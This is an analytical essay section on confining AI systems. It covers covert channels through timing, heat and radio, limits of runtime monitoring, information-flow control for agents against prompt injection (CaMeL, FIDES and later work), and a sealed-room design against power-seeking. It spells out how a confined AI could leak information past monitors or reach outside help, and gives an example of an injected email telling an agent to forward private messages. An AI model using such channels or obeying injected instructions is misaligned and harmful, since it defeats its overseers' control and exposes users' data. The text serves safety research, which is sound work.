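An AI could also send signals on purpose, without trial and error, if it knew enough about its hardware. Ammann limits the proposal to AI that cannot discover and exploit new physical principles. This excludes some extreme cases, but signaling through heat, timing or radio emission requires no new principles, so a system well within the limit might know how to do it.

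### One-bit answers and runtime monitoring

Critics have asked whether an AI could hide harmful information in a correct answer. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is correct and unique. The AI can then choose only whether to give the answer or decline, which limits its influence to one bit. If uniqueness is too demanding, the verifier could instead limit how much information the choice of answer can carry.

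Limiting each answer to one bit is a strong defence against hidden messages in the text, but the limit doesn't cover when the answer arrives or how much energy the AI uses. A comment on Ammann's post raises this problem. If the AI can choose among 1,024 delays that an observer can distinguish, each response can carry 10 extra bits. Over 1,000 questions, the maximum rises from 1,000 bits to 11,000. Releasing every response after a fixed delay would close the timing channel, although an observer could still learn something from the energy use.

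Another defence is to monitor the system while it runs. Ammann suggests comparing sensor readings with the model's predictions and switching to a more cautious controller if they disagree. This works well when the danger is a temperature above 30 °C. Monitoring does not detect a message encoded in temperature changes between 24 and 26 °C, because every reading agrees with the model. Switching controllers also cannot retrieve information that has already left the room.

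Tschantz and colleagues proved that no test of a system's inputs and outputs alone can soundly establish noninterference, or even interference. Any finite record could have come from a system that ignores the protected input, or from one that would have responded differently to an untried input.

They recommend randomised experiments instead. An operator could repeatedly pick one of two acceptable answers at random, release it, and measure the temperature. A consistent temperature difference between the two answers would be strong statistical evidence that the choice of answer affects the temperature. As with the leakage tests on chips, finding no difference would not rule out an effect too small to detect. To test the effects of computing the answers as well, the operator would have to randomise the questions.

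One commenter who attended the workshop where the framework paper was drafted calls the claim that useful overapproximations are feasible "risible". The commenter supports runtime monitoring but says it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The claim about monitoring goes too far, because a guarantee can depend on conditions, some of which a monitor can check. The doubt about useful overapproximations is stronger for confinement, because a model that allows every possible physical dependency cannot prove that an output is confined.

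Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to prefer a stated model to an informal judgement. But a modeller who leaves out radio assumes that it doesn't matter, and the model's equations don't show that assumption. A confinement certificate would be less misleading if it came with a list of excluded effects, like the one seL4's developers provide for their proofs.

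### Information-flow control for AI agents

Software designers have begun to restrict how information flows through AI agents, which are systems that let a language model use tools such as email. The usual threat is *prompt injection*, where an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. For example, an attacker might send an email containing an instruction to forward the user's private messages.

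*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues that uses two language models. One model turns the user's request into a plan, while the other handles untrusted content and must answer in a fixed format. Each piece of data carries labels that record where it came from and who may access it. The system checks these labels before it runs a tool.

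Tallam and Miller, who work at a security company, describe three remaining leaks:

- A program requests a web page as many times as a secret number, so the site's access log reveals the number.
- An error occurs only if a secret meets a certain condition, which reveals one bit each time.
- A program waits longer for some secrets than for others.

They recommend limiting loops, handling errors and successes the same way, and padding sensitive operations to their longest duration. They also want a machine-checked noninterference proof for CaMeL.

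*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that also tracks labels. It blocks a consequential action if the agent's decision to take it depends on untrusted data. It can hide untrusted text from the main model, or let a separate model extract only a yes-or-no answer, which limits the text's influence to one bit. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt-injection attack in a standard benchmark.

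Costa and colleagues prove *explicit secrecy*, which is weaker than noninterference. Under explicit secrecy, secret data cannot flow directly into anything an attacker can see, but secrets can affect which actions the agent takes. Suppose an agent reads a private message and searches a public website only if the message says yes. The search contains no secret data, so explicit secrecy holds, but the website's owner learns the answer from whether the search happens.

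They consider full noninterference too restrictive because it would effectively ban any tool call with public effects after the agent had read private data, making many ordinary tasks impossible. Their model also excludes timing and network packet lengths, so it wouldn't cover the leak that revealed the topics of encrypted chatbot conversations.

Later work addresses the agent's choices but leaves out most physical effects. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) introduces a small programming language for agents and proves a probabilistic form of noninterference. The theorem covers leaks through an agent's decisions but not leaks through whether a program finishes.

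*PerMIT* (2026) gives machine-checked theorems about the integrity of an agent's long-term memory. The agent can learn the time only through a tool, and the model treats that reading like any other tool data. But the proof excludes delays that an outside party can measure, so it limits how timing can affect the agent's memory but not what timing can reveal to others.

*GIF* (2026) argues that noninterference is too strong a goal for language models, because any word in the input may slightly affect any later word. Its method measures how much small changes to part of the input alter the output probabilities, so that a policy can allow weak influences and block strong ones. A limit on physical leakage could work similarly, but it would require measuring the hardware as well as the text.

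### A sealed room that ends the episode

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) combines a physical barrier with the AI's incentives. A human operator works with the AI inside a sealed room and gives it rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and the AI is designed to maximise only its reward during the current episode. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the AI eventually has no incentive to seek power in the outside world.

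The output can still have large effects after the operator leaves, for example if the operator follows the AI's advice. This is intentional, since an AI that could never influence anyone would be useless. The design relies on the outside world being unable to affect the AI's reward before the door opens.

This is easier to achieve than strict confinement. Even if a faint radio signal can escape from the room, the AI would benefit from sending it only if someone or something outside responded and changed what happened in the room before the episode ended. An engineer therefore needs to block only one direction, either the signal going out or the response coming back.

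An AI could still deliberately exploit a physical channel that the world model omits. If it could signal to another computer through the power cable, and that computer could persuade someone to break into the room, the AI might gain a reward from its influence outside. A model that included only the screen, the keyboard and the door would omit this path. The proof assumes the room is isolated, so engineers would have to establish that through shielding, filtered power and measurements at the walls.

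The design also depends on the AI pursuing only reward within the episode. A system that learned some other goal during training might try to influence the world after the door opened, and the sealed walls would not stop it from doing so through the operator.
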